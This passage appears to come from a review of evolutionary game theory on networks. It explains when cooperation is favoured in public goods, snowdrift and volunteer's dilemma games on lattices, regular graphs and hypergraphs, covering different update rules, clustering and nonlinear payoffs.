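In a linear public goods game with random groups, defection wins from any starting point as long as r is below the group size. But cooperators can survive the same game on a network where every player has the same number of neighbours. Every contribution is worth the same and every player has the same number of links, so cooperators' survival must depend on who meets whom and who copies whom.

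### Blocks of cooperators on a grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May made this point in 1992 with a model that involves no chance after the starting position. Players sit on a square grid, and each player's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares. Each player plays a two-person game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b > 1 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. All players then apply the copy-the-best rule at the same time.

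With these payoffs, a player who meets a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect, so the game is not quite a strict dilemma. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, gives defectors a tiny positive payoff when they meet each other. A player then earns more by defecting whatever their eight neighbours do, so any cooperators that survive do so in a strict dilemma.

A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears in one round, but a three-by-three block can hold out. The cooperator in the middle earns 8 because all its neighbours cooperate. A defector outside the block touches at most three of its members, so it earns at most 3b. The other eight cooperators all have the middle one as a neighbour, so they keep cooperating as long as b is below 8/3. If b is below 5/3, the block also grows, because a defector beside it earns less than the 5 points earned by the cooperator in the middle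 of each edge.

Defectors in a large square block earn most at its corners, where each touches five cooperators and earns 5b. The highest payoff among nearby cooperators is 8, so defectors spread from the corners if b is above 8/5. When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight borders while defectors advance at corners. In Nowak's simulations on a grid of 10,000 players, clusters of cooperators in this range kept growing, colliding and breaking up, but the share of players who cooperated stayed close to 30 per cent. Below 8/5 cooperators held most of the grid, and above 5/3 a few unchanging blocks of them survived among defectors.

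According to *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022), each player in the original model also played against itself. This adds 1 to every cooperator's score and nothing to a defector's, which moves the restless range to between 9/5 and 2.

These results depend on the grid and on copying without mistakes. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared grids with well-mixed populations and found that space helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma only in a small range of payoffs. According to EvoLudo, his collection of online tutorials, clusters survive under error-free copying roughly as long as T is below S + 5/3, and noise tends to shrink that range. According to *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026), cooperators in a rectangle at least three squares wide and three long can't be invaded even when b is between 5/3 and 8/3. Random regular networks have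 no such rectangles, although every player still has eight neighbours, so a general explanation can't rely on them.

### Copying is enough to bring cooperators together

Suppose payoffs don't matter, and each step replaces a random player with a copy of one of its neighbours, chosen at random. Cooperators still end up beside other cooperators, and we can calculate how strongly they cluster.

Let p be the chance that any given neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q the same chance for a neighbour of a defector. When a cooperator takes over a defector's place, the neighbour it copied is certainly a cooperator. The other k − 1 neighbours used to surround a defector, so on average (k − 1)q of them cooperate. The network therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q links between cooperators. When a defector takes over a cooperator's place, the neighbour it copied is a defector, and the other k − 1 used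 to surround a cooperator, so the network loses (k − 1)p such links. Without any influence from payoffs the two replacements are equally common, so the number of links between cooperators holds steady when

(k − 1)p = 1 + (k − 1)q.

On average, a cooperator has one more cooperator among any k − 1 of its neighbours than a defector has, whatever share of the population cooperates. If everyone has four neighbours and a tenth of the population cooperates, 40 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 7 per cent of a defector's.

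Under weak selection this arrangement settles long before the overall share of cooperators changes much, so we can treat the difference of one as always in place. The argument uses *pair approximation*, which assumes that the strategy of a player's neighbour depends on the player's strategy but not on the strategies of anyone further away. This is correct on an infinite network without loops and nearly correct on large random regular networks, where short loops are rare.

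### The benefit has to exceed the cost times the number of neighbours

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) turned this difference into a threshold. In its game, a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour, and the neighbour receives a benefit b. The giver gets no share of that benefit, so switching to cooperation lowers the payoff of a player with k neighbours by kc, whatever the neighbours do. The game is a strict dilemma whenever b > c.

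Take a cooperator and a defector who compete for a vacated place under death-birth. Both received the same from the player who has gone, so that part cancels out. On its other k − 1 links the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector has, which is worth b. The cooperator has also paid c on all k of its links. It has the higher payoff if b − kc is above zero, or

b/c > k.

With four neighbours, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. Above the threshold, a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population is greater than 1/Z, and a single defector's is less. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare this to Hamilton's rule, under which helping relatives can evolve if b/c exceeds one divided by their relatedness. Here 1/k takes the place of relatedness, so having fewer neighbours has the same effect as being more closely related.

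To test the rule, Ohtsuki and colleagues placed one cooperator at random among 99 or 499 defectors and counted how often its strategy took over in a million runs, on cycles, lattices, random regular networks and others. Cooperators never beat 1/Z below the threshold, but in some cases they needed a benefit somewhat above it. The gap was largest with ten neighbours and shrank in the larger population. Later exact work explains why. On a regular network of Z players the condition is

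b/c > (Z − 2)/(Z/k − 2).

With ten neighbours, the threshold is 12.25 in a population of 100 and 10.4 in a population of 500. If players are linked to half of the population or more, no benefit is large enough. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) extends exact conditions of this kind to networks whose links differ in strength, provided that each player's link strengths add up to the same total. An "effective degree" then replaces k, so a person with many weak ties and a few strong ones counts as having few neighbours.

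### Competing with a neighbour removes the advantage

Under pairwise comparison, strategies change only where a cooperator and a defector are linked, so these two are now the rivals. The cooperator still has, on average, one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. The two therefore have the same number of cooperating neighbours on average and receive the same average benefit. The cooperator bears a cost of kc and the defector bears none, so selection opposes cooperation however large b is.

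Birth-death updating gives the same result for the same reason. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) showed in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* that under weak selection the two rules lead to identical equations for the share of each strategy.

The network creates as much assortment under pairwise comparison as under death-birth, but the benefit goes to different players. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with the neighbours it gives to. Under death-birth, its competitors are two steps away, where its gifts don't reach them. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, proved a general version of this for games with any number of players and strategies. A strategy spreads under pairwise comparison if its players earn more than their neighbours, and under death-birth if they earn more than their neighbours' neighbours.

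As a model of learning, death-birth oddly assumes that people changing strategy look at how well each neighbour is doing but ignore how well they were doing themselves. Ohtsuki and colleagues also tried a rule between the two extremes, which they call *imitation*. A random player compares its own payoff with those of all its neighbours, then keeps its strategy or takes one of theirs, with chances in proportion to payoff. The threshold rises from k to k + 2 because defectors at a border earn more than cooperators there, so they are less likely to change.

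| Update rule | Whose payoffs compete | Cooperation favoured if |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | The neighbours of a vacated place | b/c > k |
| Imitation | A player and all its neighbours | b/c > k + 2 |
| Pairwise comparison | A player and one neighbour | Never |
| Birth-death | The whole population, but a copy replaces a neighbour | Never |

The gap between the last two rows and the first two depends on a detail of how people learn that can't be inferred from the payoffs. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying the rule to people.

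### Public goods games with hosted groups

When every player hosts a public goods game, a cooperator pays 1 in each of its k + 1 groups, and every contribution gives each member of the group r/(k + 1), which one can call a share. The number of shares that a cooperator gives to another player is then simply the number of groups the two have in common. On a network without short loops:

- It shares all k + 1 of its groups with itself.
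- It shares two groups with each neighbour, one that it hosts and one that the neighbour hosts.
- It shares one group with each neighbour's neighbour, the one hosted by the player between them.

With k neighbours and k(k − 1) players two steps away, the shares total (k + 1) + 2k + k(k − 1) = (k + 1)², as they should for k + 1 groups of k + 1 members each.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete under death-birth for the vacant place between them. Both rivals benefited equally from whatever the place's former occupant and its other neighbours contributed, so those contributions cancel out and three differences remain.

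1. The cooperator's own contributions give k + 1 shares to itself and one to the defector, which puts it k shares ahead.
2. Each rival has k − 1 other neighbours, who share two groups with it and none with the competitor. The cooperator has one more cooperator among them, which is worth two shares.
3. Behind those neighbours are (k − 1)² players who share one group with their own rival and none with the other. The cooperator again has one more cooperator on its side, worth one share.

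The same copying argument explains the extra cooperator two steps away. With each step, the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chance of finding a cooperator shrinks by a factor of k − 1, while the number of players grows by the same factor, so the expected surplus is one at every distance. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes the typical invading cluster as a half line with the competing player at its tip.

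In total the cooperator is k + 3 shares ahead and has paid k + 1, so it earns more than its rival if (k + 3)r/(k + 1) > k + 1, or

r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3).

With four neighbours and groups of five, the threshold is 25/7, or about 3.57. The game is a strict dilemma up to r = 5, so when r is between 3.57 and 5, selection favours cooperation even though every player would earn more by defecting, whatever the others did. On a cycle with groups of three, where the half line is the actual arrangement, the threshold is 1.8. Cooperators therefore advanced at the border in the earlier example, in which r was 2.

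Under pairwise comparison the two rivals are neighbours, and the count comes out differently. The cooperator's own contributions give k + 1 shares to itself and two to the defector, a lead of k − 1. Its other neighbours share two groups with it and one with the defector, so the extra cooperator among them is worth one share instead of two. The extra cooperator a step further back is worth one share, as before. The lead is k + 1 shares, and the condition becomes

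r > k + 1.

The threshold multiplication factor equals the group size, which is where the game stops being a dilemma. In a finite population, too, the threshold is the same as for random groups of k + 1 players. Under weak selection and pairwise comparison, a regular network therefore does not help cooperators in a linear public goods game.

Wang and Su argue that public goods games have an advantage over two-person games because cooperation can win under every common update rule. But on regular networks under pairwise comparison, it wins only when contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in. The network then helps imitators find the choice a self-interested player would make anyway.

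The threshold under death-birth updating also depends on population size. On a square lattice where everyone has four neighbours, it is 4.6 in a population of 25, 3.77 in a population of 100, and close to 3.57 only in much larger ones.

Cooperation also does better when players host groups than when they play their neighbours one at a time. In a two-person public goods game, a contribution has a net cost to the giver of 1 − r/2 and gives the neighbour r/2. The rule b/c > k then becomes r > 2k/(k + 1), which is r > 1.6 with four neighbours. A two-person game is a dilemma up to r = 2, so cooperation wins in the top fifth of the range from 0 to 2. In hosted groups of five, it wins in the top two sevenths of the range from 0 to 5. The share is larger because cooperators two steps behind the border also support the one at the front.

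This advantage fades if the number of neighbours grows with group size. The critical r is 60 per cent of the group size in groups of three, 71 per cent in groups of five and 82 per cent in groups of nine, and it approaches 100 per cent in very large groups. *When selection pays* (2024) studies players who form groups with only some of their neighbours. The critical r is then always lower than with full groups. But smaller groups are also a dilemma over a smaller range of r, so part of the improvement comes from a weaker dilemma.

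### What triangles add

The count above assumed that no two neighbours of a player are linked to each other. Wang and Su recount that Li and colleagues derived thresholds for infinite populations using pair approximation, which cannot capture such clustering, and that Su and colleagues then found a way to include clustering in finite populations.

Clustering enters the threshold in a simple way. Let t be the average number of neighbours that two linked players have in common. In a large regular network under death-birth, the condition is

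r > (k + 1)²/(k + 3 + t).

Two linked players share one more group for each neighbour they have in common, so they share 2 + t groups on average. A cooperator still gives away (k + 1)² shares in total, so triangles move shares from players two steps away to direct neighbours. This helps cooperators under death-birth updating, where they compete with players two steps away.

On a square grid where each player's neighbours are the eight surrounding players, a player shares four neighbours with each player directly beside, above or below it and two with each player diagonal to it. The average is 3, so t is 3. The formula then gives a threshold of 81/14, or 5.79, which matches Wang and Su's figure for groups of nine. Without triangles the threshold would be 7.36. Loops of four players, which are common on a square grid, do not affect it.

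| Network | Neighbours (k) | Neighbours in common (t) | Still a dilemma up to r = | Death-birth favours cooperation above r = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Square lattice | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3.57 |
| Kagome lattice (triangles joined at their corners) | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.13 |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4.45 |
| Square grid with eight neighbours | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5.79 |

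The square and kagome lattices give the cleanest comparison, because players have four neighbours in both. Linked players have no neighbours in common on the square lattice but share one on the kagome lattice, and this lowers the threshold from 3.57 to 3.13.

Under pairwise comparison, the threshold stays at k + 1 however many triangles there are, because the neighbours who receive the extra shares are the competitors. Wang and Su found the same contrast on small-world networks, where clustering made a notable difference only under death-birth updating. They explain that players in hosted groups affect people two steps away, and people two steps apart compete only under death-birth updating.

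### Simulations in which payoffs matter a great deal

All the thresholds so far assume weak selection. Most simulations use very strong selection instead, nearly always with pairwise comparison. Their noise level, K, is one divided by the strength of selection. With K = 0.1, a player almost always copies a neighbour who earns 1 more.

Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, ran the game on square lattices of 400 to 2,000 players on a side. Each player earned a payoff only from the group of five that it hosted, and K was 0.1. From random starting positions, cooperators died out when r was below 4.526 and survived above it.

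Under weak selection, the threshold for pairwise comparison is r = 5, whether players count one group or all five. Strong selection therefore lets cooperators survive inside the dilemma, but only where the temptation to defect is already slight, since a contributor gets back 91 per cent of its contribution at r = 4.526. Just above this value, cooperators live in isolated colonies that move over the lattice, merge, split and sometimes vanish. Their share of the population rises quickly as r increases further.

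Pair approximation put the threshold at 2.694, far too low. The method is accurate under weak selection, where clusters form as if payoffs didn't matter and it is enough to know how often neighbours share a strategy. When payoffs decide nearly every change of strategy, the shapes of whole clusters matter, and pairs of players give little information about them.

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, varied the noise and the group size, and divided r and K by the group size to compare groups of different sizes fairly. Players added up their payoffs from all their groups. Half the players cooperated at the start, and the lattices had 400 to 1,600 players on a side.

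On the square lattice, noise affected two-person games differently from hosted groups of five. In the two-person games, cooperators survived at the lowest r when there was a moderate amount of noise. With almost no noise, or with a great deal, the lattice gave no advantage and cooperation needed r above 2, where the game is no longer a dilemma. The result for high noise agrees with the weak-selection threshold. In groups of five, the less noise there was, the lower the r at which cooperators could survive. Results were similar on the honeycomb lattice and on a random regular network with four neighbours.

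In earlier work on two-person games, cooperators did well without noise only on lattices with triangles. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the change to hosted groups, which link players who aren't neighbours and so in effect create triangles even on networks without them. They tested the idea on the triangular lattice, which has real triangles, and found that less noise lowered the threshold both for two-person games and for groups of seven. The explanation fits all the networks they tried, though it rests on comparing the shapes of curves. It also means that triangles can matter under pairwise comparison, but only when selection is strong.

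In these simulations, when r is divided by group size, cooperators could survive at a lower value in groups of five than in pairs, but they needed a slightly higher value to drive out all defectors. The range in which both persist was therefore wider at both ends. Szolnoki and Perc later studied larger groups on the square lattice in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation* (2011), reasoning that group interactions tend to "blur the trails" of those who defect. *Effects of group size and noise on cooperation in population evolution* (2024) reports from this line of work that the mixed range widens as groups grow.

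In larger groups, more cooperators survive alongside defectors, but full cooperation is harder to reach. In all these comparisons, r is measured relative to group size. In absolute terms, a group of five still needs a much higher r than a pair.

### Why exact answers stop at weak selection

A population of 100 players, each of whom either cooperates or defects, can be in about 10³⁰ different states. The chance of moving from one state to another depends on everybody's payoffs, which depend on where the cooperators are. In a well-mixed population only the number of cooperators matters, so there are just 101 states to track. On a network, two states with the same number of cooperators can develop quite differently. Ten cooperators in a block on Nowak's grid may survive for good, while ten scattered ones disappear after one round.

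In 2015, Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak studied how hard it is to compute the chance that a newcomer takes over a structured population. As Wang and colleagues summarise the result, no simple formula exists for the general case unless P = NP, that is, unless computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has proved it either way. The result concerns networks and games in general, so a formula could still exist for a particular lattice.

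Weak selection avoids the difficulty because payoffs only slightly affect which strategies are copied. One can first work out how strategies would spread if payoffs had no influence, then average the small effect of payoffs over the arrangements that arise. In a linear game, this average depends only on how often pairs of players have the same strategy. Two players have the same strategy if both strategies were copied, directly or through others, from the same earlier player, so the calculation requires the average time for two such lines of descent to meet when traced back in time. For 100 players, this means solving 4,950 linear equations, one for each pair, which a computer does quickly. On a regular lattice, the equations are symmetrical enough to solve by hand, which gives exact thresholds such as (k + 1)²/(k + 3 + t).

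The method also works for any starting arrangement of cooperators, and *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* gives the exact conditions under weak selection. The benchmark is then the initial share of cooperators instead of 1/Z. The result also depends on where the cooperators are placed, which enters the conditions through a few averages over each player's neighbours and neighbours' neighbours.

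But such a threshold shows only whether weak selection favours cooperation, and stronger selection can reverse the effect. On the square lattice under pairwise comparison, weak selection opposes cooperation at r = 4.7, and a lone cooperator has less than a 1/Z chance of taking over. At the same r, cooperators persist in Szabó and Hauert's model when K = 0.1 and half of the players start as cooperators. These results do not contradict each other, because they differ in starting point and measure of success as well as strength of selection.

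## Payoff shape and regular networks together

In a linear game, a cooperator's advantage depends only on how many other cooperators it meets on average. When each further contribution is worth more or less than the one before, it also matters how those cooperators are spread over its groups. For example, two cooperators in one group and none in another give a different total payoff from one in each. A theory of nonlinear games on networks therefore has to include the makeup of whole groups.

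### Weights from the network, gains from the payoffs

In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, by Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), each player's payoff comes from a single game with all its k neighbours, so the game has n = k + 1 players. Strategies change by death-birth updating under weak selection. The paper says selection favours cooperation if one cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than one defector among cooperators.

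Their condition compares a group with its mirror image, in which everybody has switched. A cooperator with j cooperating co-players earns C(j). If the whole group switches at once, the same player is a defector, the n − 1 − j co-players who used to defect now cooperate, and the player earns D(n − 1 − j). The difference, C(j) − D(n − 1 − j), is the *gain from flipping*. Selection favours cooperation if

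σ₀[C(0) − D(n − 1)] + σ₁[C(1) − D(n − 2)] + … + σₙ₋₁[C(n − 1) − D(0)] > 0.

The weights σ are called *structure coefficients*. They depend on the network and the update rule but not on the payoffs, so the same weights apply to every game with that network and update rule. Peña and colleagues scale them to add up to 1, so the sum is an average gain.

In a large well-mixed population, all n weights are equal. The gains from flipping then have the same sum as the gains from switching, because each C(j) and each D(j) occurs once in both sums. In a strict dilemma that sum is negative, so cooperation can win only if the weights are unequal.

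On a cycle, the weights follow from the payoffs near a border between a long row of cooperators and a long row of defectors. Each player plays one three-person game with its left and right neighbours. The last cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns C(1), and the cooperator behind it earns C(2). The first defector earns D(1), and the defector behind it earns D(0).

As in the earlier example of a cycle under death-birth, two contests decide which way the border moves: C(1) against D(0) when the first defector vacates its place, and C(2) against D(1) when the last cooperator does. Under weak selection, a player's chance of winning is one half plus a small amount proportional to its lead in payoff. The border therefore moves towards the defectors on average if C(1) − D(0) and C(2) − D(1) add up to more than zero, or

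C(1) + C(2) > D(1) + D(0).

C(0) and D(2) are missing because nobody at such a border has two neighbours of the opposite type, which happens only while a newcomer is still alone. In a population of 100, the exact weights are 0.005, 0.5 and 0.495.

Take the three-person game in which each contribution is worth half the one before, with r = 2.8.

| Cooperators among the other two (j) | C(j) | D(j) | Gain from switching | Gain from flipping | Weight, random groups | Weight, long cycle |
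|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.07 | −1.47 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.40 | −0.77 | 0.63 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Switching from defection to cooperation always lowers a player's own payoff, so the game is a strict dilemma. The weighted gain from switching is −0.46 in random groups and +0.05 on the cycle, so selection favours cooperation on the cycle.

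Cooperation can win on the cycle when r > 6/(1 + w)², where w is the shape factor. The threshold is 2.67 for w = 0.5, 1.5 for the linear game (w = 1) and 0.96 for w = 1.5. The game stops being a strict dilemma at r = 3, 3 and 1.33 respectively. Cooperation can therefore win inside the dilemma for all three shapes, and the same holds for any w between about 0.41 and 2.41.

These thresholds depend on players earning only from the game they host themselves. If they also earn from the games their neighbours host, the weights on a long cycle become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The threshold then rises from 1.5 to 1.8 in the linear game, and from 2.67 to 3.13 with w = 0.5, where 3.13 is above the range in which the game is a dilemma. Peña and colleagues connect this to earlier work on two-person games, in which cooperation did best when players interacted with exactly the people they copied.

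Peña and colleagues estimated the weights for networks with three or more neighbours using pair approximation, which ignores loops. With three neighbours, the weights for j = 0 to 3 are about 5, 22, 42 and 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent each in random groups. The network therefore shifts weight from groups with few cooperators to groups with many. This favours cooperation in any game where every player earns more as more co-players cooperate, because C(j) then rises with j while D(n − 1 − j) falls, so the gain from flipping can only grow. They checked numerically that the weights shift this way for every number of neighbours k from 3 to 100.

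In a linear game, only the average value of j under the weights matters. This average is k/2 in random groups and (k + 1)/2 on the network, so the network's only effect is to raise it by half a cooperator. This lowers the threshold from r = n to r = n/2.

Su, Zhou and Wang (2019), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity*, extended the method to players whose links differ in kind, such as friends and strangers. The weight of a particular mix of cooperating friends and strangers is the old weight for that many cooperators, multiplied by the chance that drawing that many cooperators at random from the neighbours would produce that mix. For two-person games, averaging the payoffs over the kinds of link is enough, and the rule b/c > k holds for the average benefit and the average cost. Strong links didn't help cooperation in this model, because the kind of link affects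 the game but not whom a player copies, so cooperators don't cluster any more tightly along strong links. Allen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a few strong ties work like having few neighbours. In the model of Su and colleagues, cooperation did spread much more easily when neighbours had to perform different subtasks to produce the benefit.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In the *volunteer's dilemma*, one cooperator is enough to provide a good worth v to every member of the group, and each volunteer pays a cost of 1. It is the threshold game with m = 1. The gain from flipping is −1 for every j except the last. When all co-players cooperate, flipping turns a group full of volunteers into one with none, and the gain is v − 1. The condition therefore reduces to

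v > 1/σₙ₋₁.

In random groups the last weight is 1/n, so in groups of five the benefit must exceed five times the cost. On a random regular network where each player has four neighbours, this threshold falls to about 4.46. The network's advantage shrinks as players have more neighbours. With two neighbours, the threshold falls from 3 in random groups to 2 on the network. With three it falls from 4 to 3.2, and with eight only from 9 to 8.82.

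A threshold game with a fixed cost is never a prisoner's dilemma, so none of this is cooperation in one. The criterion is also demanding, because volunteering can persist without meeting it. In groups of five with v = 4, about 29 per cent of a large well-mixed population keep volunteering, yet a lone defector is more likely to take over than a lone volunteer.

If volunteers split the cost between them, the game can be a strict dilemma. A lone volunteer bears the full cost of 1 and loses when v is below 1, and a player does better by defecting if someone else in the group volunteers. Three volunteers on a cycle still earn more than three defectors if v is above 1/3. Selection favours volunteering on a long cycle when v is above 5/6, so it favours cooperation in a strict dilemma when v is between 5/6 and 1. In random groups of three, the threshold is 11/6. With three neighbours instead of two,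 the threshold on the network is 1.20, and the game is no longer a strict dilemma at that value.

Peña and colleagues tested the weights by simulating populations of 100 and 500 on random regular networks, on rings where each player has several neighbours on either side, and on lattices. They estimated each fixation probability from ten million runs in the smaller population. The formulas fitted cycles and random regular networks well, but on the more clustered rings and on the lattices, cooperation needed a higher benefit than predicted. In the volunteer's dilemma without cost sharing, rings and lattices with six or more neighbours were worse for cooperation than random groups, even though players updated by death-birth under weak selection, conditions that would have helped cooperators in any linear game.

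The formulas assume that a network has no loops, so they can't explain this. A probable reason is that two rivals for a vacant place are often neighbours on a clustered network. The volunteer then provides the good for its own competitor, which gets the full benefit from one volunteer. In a linear game, the other cooperators around a cooperator make up for that loss, but in the volunteer's dilemma they add nothing to its payoff.

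The result also depends on how much a mutant differs from everybody else. In another branch of the theory, players cooperate with some probability, and mutants do so with a slightly different probability. A single number then describes the network for any group size, and the theory predicts that under death-birth updating the network helps cooperation in every game where payoffs rise with the number of cooperators. Peña and colleagues point out that this doesn't match their simulations of volunteers on rings and lattices, where each player either cooperates or defects.

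### Players who belong to several groups

Sheng and colleagues give formulas for large regular hypergraphs, where every player belongs to g groups of size n. The formulas are for weak selection and death-birth updating, in which a player copies one of their co-players.

As on ordinary networks, copying alone gives a cooperator one more cooperating co-player, on average, across its g − 1 other groups than a defector has. For a linear game, this average is all one needs. If contributing to a group costs c and gives each co-player b, selection favours cooperation when b/c > g, whatever the group size. In the public goods game a contributor gets r/n of its own contribution back, so the net cost per group is 1 − r/n, while each co-player receives r/n. The threshold is therefore

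r* = ng/(g + 1).

For curved games, one also needs the probability of each possible mix of cooperators and defectors in a group. Suppose a tenth of the population cooperates and everyone plays in groups of three. A cooperator's two co-players both cooperate 1 per cent of the time in random groups, about 9 per cent of the time on a hypergraph where everyone belongs to four groups, and about 38 per cent of the time on one where everyone belongs to two. Under synergy, a group in which everyone cooperates is worth far more than one in which only some do, but under discounting it is worth only a little more.

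For games of two and three players, the thresholds are:

- n = 2: r* = 6g² / [(g + 1)(g(w + 2) + w − 1)]
- n = 3: r* = 36g²(2g − 1) / [(g + 1)(w²(4g² + 3) + w(8g² − 6) + 3(2g − 1)²)]

Above r*, a lone cooperator at a random position has more than a 1/Z chance of taking over the population. Sheng and colleagues compared the formulas with two million simulated runs per data point in a population of 95 and found close agreement.

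The table gives the thresholds for groups of three. The last column is the limit in which everyone belongs to very many groups, which amounts to random mixing.

| Shape factor w | Strict dilemma ends at r = | r* with g = 2 | r* with g = 4 | r* with random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.22 | 3.59 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 2.18 |

With four groups per player, the hypergraph lowers the threshold for all three shapes, but the threshold falls inside the strict dilemma only in the linear game. Under discounting, selection starts to favour cooperation at r = 3.59, where a player surrounded by defectors already does better by cooperating. With w = 1.5, the threshold is 1.68, much lower than in the linear game, but the dilemma ends at r = 1.33. Above that value, a player whose co-players both cooperate does better by cooperating too, and the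 game at the threshold is a stag hunt.

With two groups per player, the threshold under synergy drops just below the end of the dilemma, 1.324 against 1.333. Under discounting it is still too high. Setting each threshold equal to the end of the dilemma shows which shapes allow cooperation to win a strict dilemma in groups of three:

| Groups per player (g) | Cooperation can win a strict dilemma if w is between |
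|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 and 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.72 and 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.87 and 1.08 |

The range shrinks toward the linear game as g grows. A regular network can therefore sustain cooperation in a strict dilemma if the benefit is only slightly curved and players belong to few groups. Synergy makes cooperation much easier to establish, but mostly by turning the game into one easier than a prisoner's dilemma.

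In two-person games with g = 4, cooperation narrowly fails to survive under discounting, where its threshold is 2.02 and the dilemma ends at 2. It survives in the linear case, with a threshold of 1.60 in a dilemma that also ends at 2, and narrowly survives under synergy, where the threshold is 1.32 and the dilemma ends at 1.33.

These thresholds depend on the criterion. If cooperators must be more likely to take over than defectors, as Peña and colleagues require, the threshold for w = 0.5 in groups of three rises from 3.22 to 3.45 with two groups per player and from 3.59 to 4.14 with four. For w = 1.5 it falls from 1.32 to 1.27 with two groups and from 1.68 to 1.52 with four. With four groups per player, cooperation meets neither criterion for either value of w while the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

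Sheng and colleagues also let players conform, so that a strategy's influence on a player grows more than proportionally with the number of people in the group who use it. Conformity hurts any rare strategy, including cooperation when it first appears. In the linear game with groups of three, g = 4 and selection of strength 0.01, the threshold rises from 2.40 to 2.50 when influence grows as the number of users raised to the power 1.01. With a power of 1.06, the threshold is 2.99 and the network loses almost all its advantage. When selection is this weak, even slight conformity can outweigh the payoffs.

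In 2024, Anzhi Sheng and other co-authors published an exact method for nonlinear games on hypergraphs, which works even on hypergraphs that are irregular or contain loops. According to Llabrés and colleagues, it shows that hypergraphs promote cooperation more than either well-mixed populations or networks of pairs, again under death-birth updating and weak selection. The number of equations grows as the population size raised to the power n + 1, where n is the group size, and reaches about a hundred million for 100 players in groups of three. Sheng and colleagues consider the method infeasible for groups of four or more, so they developed the approximate formulas.

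*Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025) reports that mixing group sizes lowers the threshold for cooperation in many-player snowdrift games, which have curved payoffs, but makes almost no difference in linear public goods games.

### Communities that rarely mix

Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, modelled populations of small communities whose members sometimes visit a neighbouring community. They used a range of group games, including linear, curved, volunteer's and threshold games. When visits are very rare, the network connecting the communities has no influence, and only the number and size of the communities matter. A new strategy first has to take over the community where it appeared and then spread to others one at a time. Pires and Broom conclude that cooperation does best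 in many small communities.

How well cooperation does again depends on the update rule. Under four of the six rules, a community's chance of spreading its strategy to a neighboring community is proportional to its members' payoff. Under weak selection, the payoff comparisons within a community and the comparison between communities then add up to the sum of the gains from switching. Cooperators therefore lose every strict dilemma, as they do in random groups.

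Under this death-birth rule, competition between communities counts double, because an outsider's payoff matters more when the residents it competes with earn little. In the linear game with many communities, cooperation wins when r exceeds half the community size. The formula ng/(g + 1) gives the same threshold when each player belongs to one group (g = 1).

### When synergy and local interaction clash

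With groups of three, synergy and the network reinforce each other. Synergy alone lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.18, four fixed groups per player lower it to 2.40, and both together lower it to 1.68. But Li, Wu and Wang found in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each alone* that the combination can also be worse for cooperation than either alone.

When players host their groups, a network that limits the number of neighbours also limits group size, which may work against synergy. If each contribution is worth 1.2 times the one before, cooperators take over random groups more readily than defectors only when r is above 2.5 in groups of three, 3.4 in groups of five, 3.9 in groups of ten and 2.1 in groups of twenty. In small groups, contributors get back a large part of their own contribution. In very large groups, the later contributions are worth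 enough to outweigh the dilution. Groups of around ten have neither advantage. If a network replaces random groups of twenty with groups of ten neighbours, the threshold before counting assortment rises from 2.1 to 3.9, and the assortment the network creates has to make up for that rise before the network brings any benefit.

The two findings don't conflict, because Sheng and colleagues hold the group size fixed while the number of groups varies. For the same reason, we can't combine the claims that synergy helps cooperation and that local interaction helps it without saying what happens to group size.

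### Snowdrift games on a grid

Cooperators survive in a snowdrift game even when groups form at random. For the two-person version, however, Hauert and Doebeli (2004) reported that spatial structure often lowers the share of cooperators, contrary to the common view that it helps cooperation. Taylor and Day wrote in their 2004 *Nature* commentary, *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, that spatial structure and finite size affect strategies "more subtly than we thought".

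*Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) extended the comparison to groups and to every value of the shape factor. Players on a 100 by 100 grid had eight neighbours each, and each played in groups of five with four randomly chosen neighbours. Half of the players cooperated at the start. Hauert ran the model with birth-death updating, death-birth updating, and a form of pairwise comparison in which a player copies a random neighbour only if that neighbour earned more.

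Three of the games would each settle at 50 per cent cooperators in random groups. On the grid, under pairwise comparison, their outcomes were quite different.

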